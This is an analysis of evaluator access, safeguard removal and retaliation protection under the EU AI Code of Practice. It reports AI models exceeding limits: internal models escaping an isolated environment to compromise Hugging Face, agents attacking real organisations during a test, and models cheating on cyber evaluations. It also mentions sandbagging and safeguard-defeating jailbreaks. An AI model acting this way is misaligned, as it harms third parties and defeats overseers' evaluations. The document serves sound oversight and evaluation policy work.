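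Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 attempts. Ten black-box runs have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it, but an evaluator who can see the model's output probabilities can read the risk directly. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, and white-box methods can help detect sandbagging, where a model underperforms on a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, accepts in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) that black-box tests are useful for a preliminary assessment, but wants deeper access for threats involving loss of control.

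Deeper access also makes leaks more damaging. An evaluator can use token probabilities to infer details of a model's architecture, and white-box access could help them reconstruct parts of the model. Companies can reduce this danger by offering selected internal measurements through an API while keeping the weights on their own servers.

Charnock and colleagues' three access levels combine the depth of access with the information and time an evaluator receives. The table compares these levels with what Measure 3.5 expressly provides for.

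| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 | Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and outputs, chains of thought, helpful-only versions, versions from during training, filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning, sampling controls, token probabilities and responses from safety filters | Adds activations, gradients, raw output scores and full access to filters | Most capable marketed version, version with fewest safeguards, and chains of thought |
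| Information | System prompt, topics covered in training, details of safeguards, statements about internal tests | Adds tool configurations, sampling settings and detailed test methods | Adds full internal test reports, a breakdown of training data and filter thresholds | None specified |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days | None specified |

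The only model access Measure 3.5 expressly provides for is black-box access, which is close to AL1 but without the accompanying information. The missing information matters because a tester who does not know the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) may mistake the effect of an instruction for a lack of ability.

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels grade how rigorous an audit is, unlike the access levels, which describe what the evaluator has to work with. The assurance levels run from time-limited system audits to continuous verification designed to withstand deception.

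### Does "adequate" mean "appropriate"?

The definition of "appropriate" in the Code's glossary allows measures to use best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to their access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, and treat AL1 as the minimum for external evaluations before release.

This interpretation does not transfer easily to access after release, because Measure 3.5 requires that access to be "adequate" and applies "appropriate" to the monitoring as a whole and to the choice of route. The mapping is also debatable because the glossary gives three ways to meet one standard, "suitable and necessary", rather than three grades for a company to choose from. A recital adds that appropriate measures will often need to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. AL1 may therefore be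 too little for a model with serious risks, even before release. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that following best practice is not necessarily enough and that the Code leaves room for disagreement.

Appendix 3.4 provides a better argument for deeper access. It entitles teams evaluating a model in the full risk assessment to "adequate access", including activations and gradients "as appropriate". An evaluator admitted under Measure 3.5 could argue that "adequate access" should mean the same thing throughout the chapter.

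The argument probably fails for activations and gradients. Appendix 3 concerns the evaluations in the full risk assessment, and Appendix 3.5 refers to Appendix 3.4 by number so that outside evaluators benefit from it. Measure 3.5 contains no such reference and has its own list of what companies must make accessible.

Charnock and colleagues reason in the opposite direction, arguing that if evaluators get the least restricted version after release under Measure 3.5, they should probably also get it for testing before release, because the security risks and costs are similar. Simply reversing this argument does not justify white-box access after release, because white-box access creates larger risks than prompting a model, and a company may admit many more people under Measure 3.5, with lighter checks.

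Appendix 3.4 provides for 20 business days of testing and for computing budgets that should allow long runs, parallel runs and repeats. These terms are easier to carry over to post-release evaluators, but only as evidence of what a competent test requires. A company that gave those evaluators three days would have to explain why they need so much less time.

The same reasoning applies to rate limits, which cap how quickly a customer can use a model. Even an unlimited free allowance is of little use to an evaluator if the rate limit is too low. To get through a billion tokens in 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, she has to use nearly 25,000 tokens a minute around the clock. At a limit of 5,000 a minute, the test would take 139 days.

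The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, is more flexible. Charnock and colleagues report that it calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends giving evaluators, where relevant, the system prompt, information about training, existing internal results and known vulnerabilities. The forum recommends fine-tuning access when a model's ordinary users can fine-tune it. Early adopters include METR and Transluce, research organisations that evaluate AI models, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

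AEF-1's test is a sensible way to interpret "adequate", although it does not bind the Code's signatories. A study of manipulation may need long conversations but few tokens, while a cyber test may need tools and a very large token allowance. If users can fine-tune a model, an evaluator who cannot do so will miss a risk that already exists on the market. This makes the evaluator's case for grey-box access much stronger than it would be if nobody outside the company could modify the model.

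### What companies have given evaluators

Published accounts describe access before release and inside companies in some detail. The arrangements below come from *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Charnock and colleagues' access paper, and two announcements: Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

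| Evaluator | Company and date | Duration | What they could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute | Anthropic, 2025 | Less than a week | Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release |
| METR | Anthropic, March 2026 | Three weeks, one person | Part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents |
| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Six days on site | How internal agents behaved during a security incident |
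| Transluce | OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six weeks on site | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Four months, six people | Alignment during training, testing and internal use |

These arrangements concern unreleased models or internal systems, not applications to test a product on the market, so none is an example of Measure 3.5 in practice. But they show how much access companies have been willing to give evaluators they know.

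Pre-release testing periods have often been short. The period for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less than a quarter of the 20 business days in the Code, although Anthropic released the model only weeks after the AI Act's duties began. By January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no company that gave outside evaluators more than 20 business days. They observe that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones.

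The depth of access has varied more. In 2023, OpenAI let some outsiders fine-tune models and see token probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic later gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with documentation of known weaknesses. But Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Short visits can still be productive, as when METR's one evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities at Anthropic. The OpenAI investigation was harder. OpenAI's internal models had escaped an isolated test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents,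 which were often unreliable.

### Embedded evaluation

Several of these projects are early forms of embedded evaluation. The European Commission defines this as evaluation with employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. An evaluator who visits a company's office to send prompts to a model has on-premise access, but she isn't embedded unless she can also look at how the company works.

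The main argument for embedding is that some dangers never appear in a finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also cause harm inside the company long before release, for instance by trying to corrupt the training of its successor. The danger also depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place it uses the model. Apollo does this kind of work and would gain from more of it, but the OpenAI incident supports its argument. Measure 3.5 would not have helped there either, since it covers only models on the market.

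In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access. Three sets of proposals for such arrangements appeared the same month.

In a paper on embedded assessments published by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators begin with three areas: how a company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models are aligned. Evaluators should see what comparable employees see, and a company that refuses a request should give its reasons. They favour continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a senior employee who is accountable for the company's response. Assessments take up the time of both evaluators and company staff, but standard contracts and a dedicated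 contact person would reduce this burden.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks for access equal to that of a company's "highly privileged employees", including access to physical spaces and private conversations with staff, with exceptions for customers' sensitive data. It also asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise. Its signatories describe embedded evaluation as complementing broader access for independent researchers, not replacing it. This matters for Measure 3.5, because a company might otherwise cite four embedded teams as a reason to turn away everyone else.

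Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer and report the results publicly. This would make it easier to tell whether an evaluator had enough access, because one could check whether the evidence settles the claim. Apollo warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

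OpenAI set out its own terms for outside assessors on 22 September, naming four areas and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, with protocols for setting scope, resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

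NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers say the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot does not provide employee-level access. The published terms support this criticism, since Transluce will review one set of internal tests and Apollo will work under "scoped rules of access". But Apollo's six people have four months, far longer than evaluators had for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work.

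The AI Office's workshop in January 2027 will cover many of the same issues. In the call for participants, the office asked whether embedded evaluators should see training data, incident records and models that a company uses only internally, and whether they should get advance notice of new training methods. It also asked how long evaluators should stay, how the parties should settle disputes over the scope of an assessment, and which risks suit this approach. The office will use applicants' proposals to select participants and compile a discussion document.

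The workshop will probably affect testing before release more than access under Measure 3.5. Elsewhere in the Code, signatories commit to model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". If embedded evaluation becomes the state of the art for some risks, the AI Office could expect companies to use it in their full risk assessments. Measure 3.5 requires only adequate access to a model on the market, and outside applicants would still have to show that they need more than the public product to test the model.

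## Whether safeguards may be removed for research

Point (3) of the access paragraph in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows evaluators to get the version of a model "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented with regard to the systemic risk". This version attempts tasks that the public product would refuse. It best shows evaluators what the model can do, but it would also be the most useful version to a criminal.

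### How refusals hide what a model can do

Suppose an evaluator gives a public model 200 tasks that could contribute to a cyberattack. The model refuses 120 of them and solves 40 of the other 80, so its measured score is 20%. If the refused tasks were as hard as the ones it attempted, it could have solved half of them too, and its score without refusals would be 50%.

An evaluator using the public version cannot check whether the tasks the model refused were as hard as the ones it attempted. Companies train models to refuse the most dangerous requests, which may also be the most difficult. Without refusals, the model would score 20% if it could solve none of the refused tasks, 35% if it could solve a quarter of them, and 80% if it could solve all of them. If the company had set its next risk tier at 40%, nobody could tell from this test whether the model had reached it.

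A helpful-only version would attempt all 200 tasks, so researchers could measure performance instead of guessing. Some uncertainty would remain, because a helpful-only version is trained differently from the public one and may be slightly better or worse at the tasks.

Refusals are harder to spot when the model works as an agent, because a model that works for an hour and then refuses the last step may look as if it tried the step and failed. Appendix 3.4 therefore entitles pre-release evaluation teams to engineering support for finding refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

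Testing a helpful-only version of a model does not fix every problem with its evaluation score. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI also found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability.

The score of the version without refusals matters even though ordinary customers never use it, because safeguards can fail, and a company may later loosen them or have the model stolen. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that defeats the safeguards of the best-defended systems. The Code asks companies to leave a safety margin for such failures when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. To judge how large the margin should be, they need to know what the model can do without its safeguards.

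### Testing the safeguards themselves

An evaluator needs the public version to find out how well the safeguards hold. Suppose the helpful-only version in the example solves 100 of the 200 tasks. The public version solved 40, so its safeguards prevented 60 of the 100 successes. This figure only covers plain requests from someone who gives up when the model refuses. Appendix 3.3 also asks companies to test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, meaning against people trying to defeat them.

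Most companies train the model to refuse harmful requests and also run separate filters, often called classifiers, that check its inputs and outputs. An evaluator can learn something different from testing the model with each combination of these safeguards.

| Version | Trained refusals | Filters | What a test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | On | On | What a customer can get from the product |
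| Filters off | On | Off | How well the model's own refusals hold if the filters fail |
| Helpful-only, filters off | Off | Off | What the model can do |

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of all three combinations on one OpenAI model. The variants shared the same checkpoint (a saved state of the trained network), which made it easier to attribute differences in behaviour to the safeguards. SecureBio found the model highly capable in biology, but not a distinct step beyond earlier models.

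The most important finding was that an early variant with its filters off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Variants with the full production safeguards always refused these requests, so testing only the public configuration would have missed the weakness. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

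SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model. Measure 3.5 therefore did not apply, and it might not guarantee access for the same test even after release. The measure covers the most capable public version and the version with the fewest safeguards, but it does not mention any version in between. A company could provide those two and withhold the variant that exposed the weakness. An evaluator who wanted to study the safeguards would have to argue that access without that variant was not "adequate".

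### What a company has to provide

The Code's obligation covers whichever existing version of a model has the fewest safeguards. Every model has such a version, though it may be the public one. The Code does not oblige a company to build a helpful-only version, which it mentions only as an example, with the words "if it exists".

The better reading is that a company must switch off filters that run outside the model if it can, and it usually can. The glossary treats versions with different safeguards as different versions of the same model, and under the recitals, the text should be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing systemic risk. A company might object that a version nobody has run does not exist yet, but changing a setting is hardly the same as building a new model.

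Providing the model without filters meets the commitment unless the company has a helpful-only version, which it would then have to provide instead. Suppose that filters caused 50 of the 120 refusals in the example and the model's own training caused the other 70. With the filters off, the model attempts 130 tasks and solves 65. Its score without any refusals must now be between 32.5% and 67.5%. This range is narrower than before but still includes the 40% tier.

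A company with a highly capable model probably has a helpful-only version or something close to it. Its pre-release evaluations must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. Its Model Report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the "fully elicited" model, whose full abilities the evaluators have brought out. A company could try to do this without a helpful-only version, but the AI Office could reasonably ask how.

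Some cases are harder:

- A company might delete its helpful-only version just after release. Measure 3.5 does not expressly oblige it to keep that version, so under the literal wording it would only have to provide whichever remaining version has the fewest safeguards. If it deleted the version to avoid giving access, the AI Office would have good reason to doubt that its monitoring was appropriate.
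- The only helpful-only version might come from an earlier stage of training. The Code asks for a version "corresponding" to the marketed one, and an older version could understate what the current product can do. The company should at least tell the evaluator about the difference.
- A company might have removed dangerous material from the training data. The Code lists this as a safety mitigation, but the company cannot switch it off without training another model, which the clause does not require. AISI found in October 2026 that such filtering was effective in open-weight protein models but might not survive further training. A test of the filtered model could therefore miss abilities that an attacker might restore.
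- An evaluator might study only one risk. The clause covers safeguards "with regard to the systemic risk", so a company can remove the cyber safeguards for a cyber evaluator and leave the biological ones in place. This reduces the danger without weakening the test.

### The Zero Energy tests

AISI's most demanding cyber test to date shows how much evaluators can learn from testing models without safeguards. The test uses a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated computer network that a model has to break into on its own. The network represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, working with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

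The AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) gives the aim as testing whether models can find and exploit an attack path autonomously. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route for the model to find, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

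| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are a strong result, but a model with a true success rate of about 78% would still achieve this one time in twenty. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

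The conditions helped the models in some ways and limited them in others. No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack, so the test did not measure whether a model could avoid detection. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so although they had no login details, they effectively started with an attacker's foothold. But they had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most corporate ones, which gave them less to navigate but also fewer ways in. AISI believes the models can probably do more than the test showed.

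A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a high-level goal. AISI considers that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly on the second criterion. If the models had refused to attack the network, the test would have provided little evidence for or against that rating.

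The GPT-6.2 Astra test falls outside Measure 3.5. AISI ran it from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released the model on 17 November, so there was no product on the market to monitor. The test is closer to external evaluation under Appendix 3.5.

The GPT-5.6 Sol test is closer to what Measure 3.5 describes, because AISI almost certainly tested a model already on sale. OpenAI released the model in July, and AISI built its harder ranges after April, spending five months on Zero Energy. But AISI has described its work with OpenAI as a voluntary collaboration, whereas Measure 3.5 provides for access through an open application process.

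AISI's November test can still help evaluators who apply under Measure 3.5, because it shows that OpenAI had a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without cyber safeguards. The company could hardly deny to a later evaluator that one had existed. The evaluator would also need a large enough allowance to repeat the test. Research credits of $1,000 would not quite cover six runs at the median cost. Twelve runs one after another would take nearly eight days at the median speed, so the evaluator would probably need to run several at once, as AISI must have done.

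### The case against wide access

Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to help with a real cyberattack. The Zero Energy results make this more worrying than it was when their paper was published in January 2026. A thief might also target an evaluator instead of the company, since small laboratories often have weaker security. If the thief obtained the weights of a helpful-only version, the company could no longer restrict or withdraw it.

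Evaluators' notes on what a model can do, or on where its filters fail, could also help an attacker if they leaked. Evaluators who work for several companies might accidentally pass one company's security knowledge to another.

These risks grow with the number of evaluators. If each one had, for illustration, an independent 1% chance of causing a serious leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five evaluators and 63% with a hundred. This is why a company might admit many people to its public version but very few to a version with safeguards removed.

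Accidents are another concern. During a routine cyber evaluation, AISI's AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October 2026, AISI examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (an attack through software or services that other organisations rely on). AISI is an expert government body, so checks on evaluators' identity and intentions would not have prevented the incident. AISI has since changed the security of its evaluations and acknowledged that work remains.

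Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can probably manage the security risks with methods that other industries already use. Personnel screening can keep out some malicious applicants, and legal agreements can deter others. Evaluators who work through an API never hold the weights, so a thief could steal only their account and their results from them. The company can limit each account to the access the evaluator needs and make it expire automatically.

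For the most sensitive work, a company can bring evaluators to a secure room on its own premises. This makes leaks less likely, but it takes up staff time and excludes people who cannot travel. Some more sophisticated alternatives are not ready for large-scale use. Secure enclaves, for example, let evaluators work on a model without exposing it, but they still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

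Logging helps a company investigate misuse and may deter evaluators from it. But the logs also contain the evaluators' test questions, which the company could use to prepare its next model for the same tests. Under Measure 3.5, companies may analyse evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Monitoring for misuse probably fits that purpose, but improving a benchmark score does not. A company could reassure evaluators by giving the logs to a separate security team that opens them only after an automated alert.

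None of this would necessarily stop an agent from attacking the wrong target. Evaluators can reduce that risk by cutting the test network off from the internet, as AISI did for Zero Energy, and by watching the agents while they work. Isolation is not completely reliable, since OpenAI's internal models escaped an isolated environment before attacking Hugging Face.

The security measures should also depend on how the evaluator gets access. Appendix 4.4 calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights. A company can reasonably apply the same check to an evaluator who receives those weights on a server, but it has a weaker case for checking one who can only send prompts. The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is available for anyone to download. A company with an exempt model would struggle to justify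 very strict conditions for evaluators.

The replies are persuasive for a small number of evaluators who work through a controlled interface, but they do not justify giving the version without safeguards to everyone with a plausible research question. An evaluator who deliberately uses it for something dangerous loses the Code's protection from retaliation, but the harm may already be done by then.

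### How trusted access programmes differ

Companies also relax safeguards for some customers. Trusted access programmes give approved professionals a version of the model that refuses less often, because their legitimate work resembles misuse. For example, a security team looking for flaws in its own software asks many of the same questions as a hacker. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cyber refusals, and that the company continues to monitor how they use it.

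These customers use the model for their own work, whereas evaluators test it to find out how dangerous it is. Customers do not have to be independent of the company, and Measure 3.5 does not entitle them to free access. A consultant who joins Daybreak to check a client's network is a customer, but if she wants to measure how much the model would help an attacker and publish the result, she should apply as an evaluator.

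A company that only offers evaluators its trusted access programme would not satisfy point (3) if it also holds a version with fewer safeguards, since the trusted version still refuses some requests. But evaluators should also be able to get the trusted version under point (1), since it may well be the most capable marketed version for the risk in question.

The trusted version should be tested separately because an approved user might misuse it or have her account stolen. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that biological evaluations had focused mostly on standard products and less consistently on trusted access. The first of its five priorities is for companies to evaluate the biological risks of trusted-access programmes.

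GovAI's other priorities are broader. It wants companies to monitor biological risks after release, with set procedures for escalating problems and reporting incidents. It also wants them to report how well their safeguards resist biological misuse, and to specify in advance how they will respond when a model reaches each capability threshold. Finally, it wants them to report in a standard format how much a model helps people with dangerous biological work, because the AI Office currently has difficulty comparing companies' results.

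GovAI's report makes nine recommendations, some of which depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. Outside evaluators can ask to test a trusted version without waiting for either. Such a test could be especially useful in biology, because a study of how much the public version helps a novice reveals little about what someone with laboratory training could do with an approved account.

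## Protection from retaliation and the right to publish

An evaluator who tests a model with its safeguards removed may find something the company does not want published. The company controls her account, and its terms of service may give it grounds to sue her. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* therefore promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, provided that they meet five conditions.

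### What counts as retaliation

The glossary does not define retaliation. A lawsuit is clearly legal retaliation, and a lawyer's letter threatening one should count too, because it would make many researchers give up. Technical retaliation would include closing an account, cutting its rate limit or quietly replacing the model being tested with a weaker version.

The phrase "legal or technical" leaves out many kinds of retaliation. A company could complain to the evaluator's university, attack her work in public or withdraw funding from a colleague's project. None of these is a technical measure, and it would be hard to call them legal ones. The Code's wording is broader for people who work for the company. Measure 8.3 includes, among its examples of a healthy risk culture, that the company does not retaliate "in any form" against people who report what they learned at work about systemic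 risks to the authorities. Its examples of retaliation include demotion, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment. Given that broader wording, it is hard to read "legal or technical" as covering every kind of pressure.

Measure 8.3 may matter to evaluators whom a company appoints before release, because the promise not to retaliate in Measure 3.5 has no equivalent in Appendix 3.5. These evaluators arguably learn about the model through "work-related activities performed for the Signatory", the phrase used in Measure 8.3. An evaluator who took her concerns to the AI Office could rely on that measure, although it is only an example of good practice and not a firm promise.

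The evaluator also has to show that the company acted because of her testing or publication. A company that closes an account over an unpaid bill is not retaliating. If it took no action on the bill for a year, then closed her account the day after she published a critical report, she has a reasonable case, but she would need the company's internal records to prove why it acted.

### The five conditions

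First, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the model's availability unless the company expressly permits it. For example, they need permission to test whether a flood of requests can take the service down. An evaluator whose script accidentally sends too many requests has not broken the condition, though she should stop once she notices.

The second condition is that evaluators must not intentionally access, modify or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they come across such data, they may collect only what is necessary, must not spread it and must delete it "as soon as legally feasible". The word "legally" allows for cases where a law or court order requires them to keep evidence for a while.

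Third, they must not deliberately use their access in a way that seriously endangers the public. This condition has to allow some dangerous questions, because evaluators need to ask them to test a helpful-only version for biological risk. An evaluator who asks for the steps to make a pathogen and stores the answer securely creates little danger. She would lose the company's protection if she tried the steps in a laboratory or posted them online.

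It is less clear whether the protection covers accidents. The AI Security Institute's agents attacked real organisations during a routine test, but the institute had not intended this, so an evaluator in the same position would probably keep her protection. Her case would be much weaker if she ran the same test again without changing anything.

Fourth, evaluators must not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others in the supply chain, for example by demanding €50,000 for silence. Telling a company that the report will come out when the agreed period ends does not breach this rule, because disclosure "under pre-agreed policies and timelines" does not count as coercion.

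The fifth condition is that evaluators follow the company's public procedure for responsible vulnerability disclosure. This condition is the most open to abuse because the company writes the procedure. The Code restricts the procedure in only one way, by limiting how long the company can delay publication. A company could add other rules, such as requiring evaluators to submit a working demonstration of every flaw. Reasonable rules of this kind help the company fix the problem. A rule that let the company edit the evaluators' conclusions would conflict with the glossary, which requires evaluators to reach their conclusions free from the company's control.

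### How long a company can delay publication

The procedure must specify that the company "cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days" after it learns of the findings, which is six weeks if there are no holidays.

Thirty business days is short by the standards of computer security. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives 90 days, more than twice as long, as the usual time for which researchers keep a flaw confidential. Thirty business days may be enough to adjust a filter, but a company that has to retrain its model could need longer. A flaw might also affect other companies' models, and those companies may have learned of it later.

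Because the period starts when the company "is made aware of the findings", the evaluator should send a dated written report to an address the company has published. Reporting each finding as it emerges is also safer. If she reports one result in January and another in March, the company could fairly claim a separate period for the second, but it has no good reason to restart the first.

A company may delay publication for longer if this is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. Suppose an evaluator finds a single prompt that defeats the biological safeguards of every model a company sells, and the company needs eight weeks to repair them. The company could easily justify a further delay of two weeks. Wanting to launch a product before publication would not be a sufficient reason.

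The Code does not specify who decides whether a longer delay is necessary. In practice the company will decide first, because it runs the procedure, but that does not make its decision final. Measure 3.5 allows a longer delay if it is "exceptionally necessary", not if the company considers it necessary. Measure 7.7, by contrast, allows a company to submit its Model Report up to 15 business days late only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Since Measure 3.5 gives nobody a similar role, the better reading is that the delay must actually be necessary and that the company has to show why.

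The word "necessary" also limits what the company can hold back. If the danger comes from the exact wording of a prompt, the evaluator can leave the prompt out and still publish how often it worked, and the company would then have no reason to delay the rest of the report. The Code sets no maximum for an exceptional delay, so a company should at least give an end date and explain what it will fix by then.

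### What companies may do with evaluators' data

When an evaluator tests a model on a company's servers, the company can usually see the evaluator's inputs and the model's outputs. Under Measure 3.5, the company may access, store and analyse the results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk from the model. It may not train its models on the inputs or outputs without the evaluator's express permission.

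The ban on training saves the evaluator from writing new questions for the company's next model. It applies even where training would make the model safer, so a company that wants to use an evaluator's successful jailbreaks (prompts that get past the safeguards) to train its model to refuse them has to ask the evaluator first.

The ban on training models on an evaluator's prompts without permission may not cover filters. The glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, which does not include a small classifier that checks users' prompts. Under the literal wording, a company could train its classifier on an evaluator's jailbreaks without permission, since it would be doing so to mitigate systemic risk. This would fix a real weakness quickly, but it would also make the test unreliable for later use, because the filter might block the original prompts and still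 miss similar ones. An evaluator who plans to repeat a test should cover filters in the access agreement or withhold some prompts from the company.

Appendix 3.5 is stricter. Companies promise not to undermine the integrity of evaluations under the appendix by storing or analysing inputs or outputs without express permission. The more natural reading is that the drafters regarded storage without permission as harmful in itself, though a company could argue that the wording allows storage that does no harm.

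| | After release (Measure 3.5) | Before release (Appendix 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Storing test inputs and outputs | Allowed, to assess and mitigate systemic risk | Only with express permission |
| Analysing them | Allowed, for the same purpose | Only with express permission |
| Training the company's models on them | Only with express permission | Not mentioned separately, but hard to do without storing them |

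The difference has a practical justification, because after release a company may admit many evaluators it knows less well, and it needs a way to notice if one of them misuses a helpful-only version. The drawback is that an evaluator with secret test questions is less protected when she applies on her own after release than when the company hires her before it.

### Researchers the company never admitted

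Many people test models through an ordinary account, without applying to anyone. It is doubtful whether the promise covers them.

Researchers whom the company did not select can argue that they are protected too, because the glossary defines "independent external" by a person's independence, not by whether the company selected them. Someone who finds a serious flaw through a $20 subscription also serves the Code's aim of assessing systemic risk just as much as a researcher the company selected.

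The narrower reading, that the promise covers only people the company has admitted, is more likely to be right. The promise concerns "the independent external evaluators", and the preceding paragraphs describe how a company selects evaluators and gives them access. The third condition also refers to "their access". Under this reading, a company can deny a troublesome researcher this protection by rejecting her application.

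Longpre and colleagues proposed the opposite approach in March 2024, more than a year before the Commission published the Code. They wanted companies to protect anyone who followed the rules, even without advance approval. They argued that this would not help criminals, because people would have to justify their conduct afterwards and would lose the protection if they had broken the law or ignored the disclosure rules.

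Their proposal drew partly on cases they knew of in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Among these cases, suspensions were most frequent at Midjourney. One artist repeatedly lost his account there, without warning, after showing that its image generator had what he called a visual plagiarism problem. The group withheld the details of most other cases to protect the researchers. It acknowledged that its sample was informal and left out people who never started because of the legal risk. These cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how common suspensions were.

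"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that companies offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers, waive the terms of service that forbid their work, and confirm their good faith if somebody else sued them. Under the technical one, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, offer a transparent appeal and reinstate wrongly suspended researchers. Universities or non-profit organisations could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse of the access keys they issued. This would have moved much of the selection of researchers away from the companies, whereas Measure 3.5 leaves it with them.

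In 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended a more cautious version, with safe harbours only for researchers and auditors who follow established best practices. They wanted to avoid a "liability gap", in which someone is harmed and nobody is held responsible.

### What companies' own policies offer

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounty programmes for other businesses, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. HackerOne lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the 2025 paper by Longpre and others on how outsiders should disclose flaws, among the recommendations behind the standard. A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service and agrees not to sue or report the researchers. The statement covers testing for "unintended outcomes" as well as security flaws. HackerOne's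 *Safe Harbor* guidance adds that a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and cannot withdraw the protection retroactively.

Older safe harbours mostly cover conventional security. IBM (2025), for example, protects people who test for "a security flaw or vulnerability". That wording clearly covers a bug that exposes customers' passwords, but perhaps not a chatbot that gives useful advice on nerve agents.

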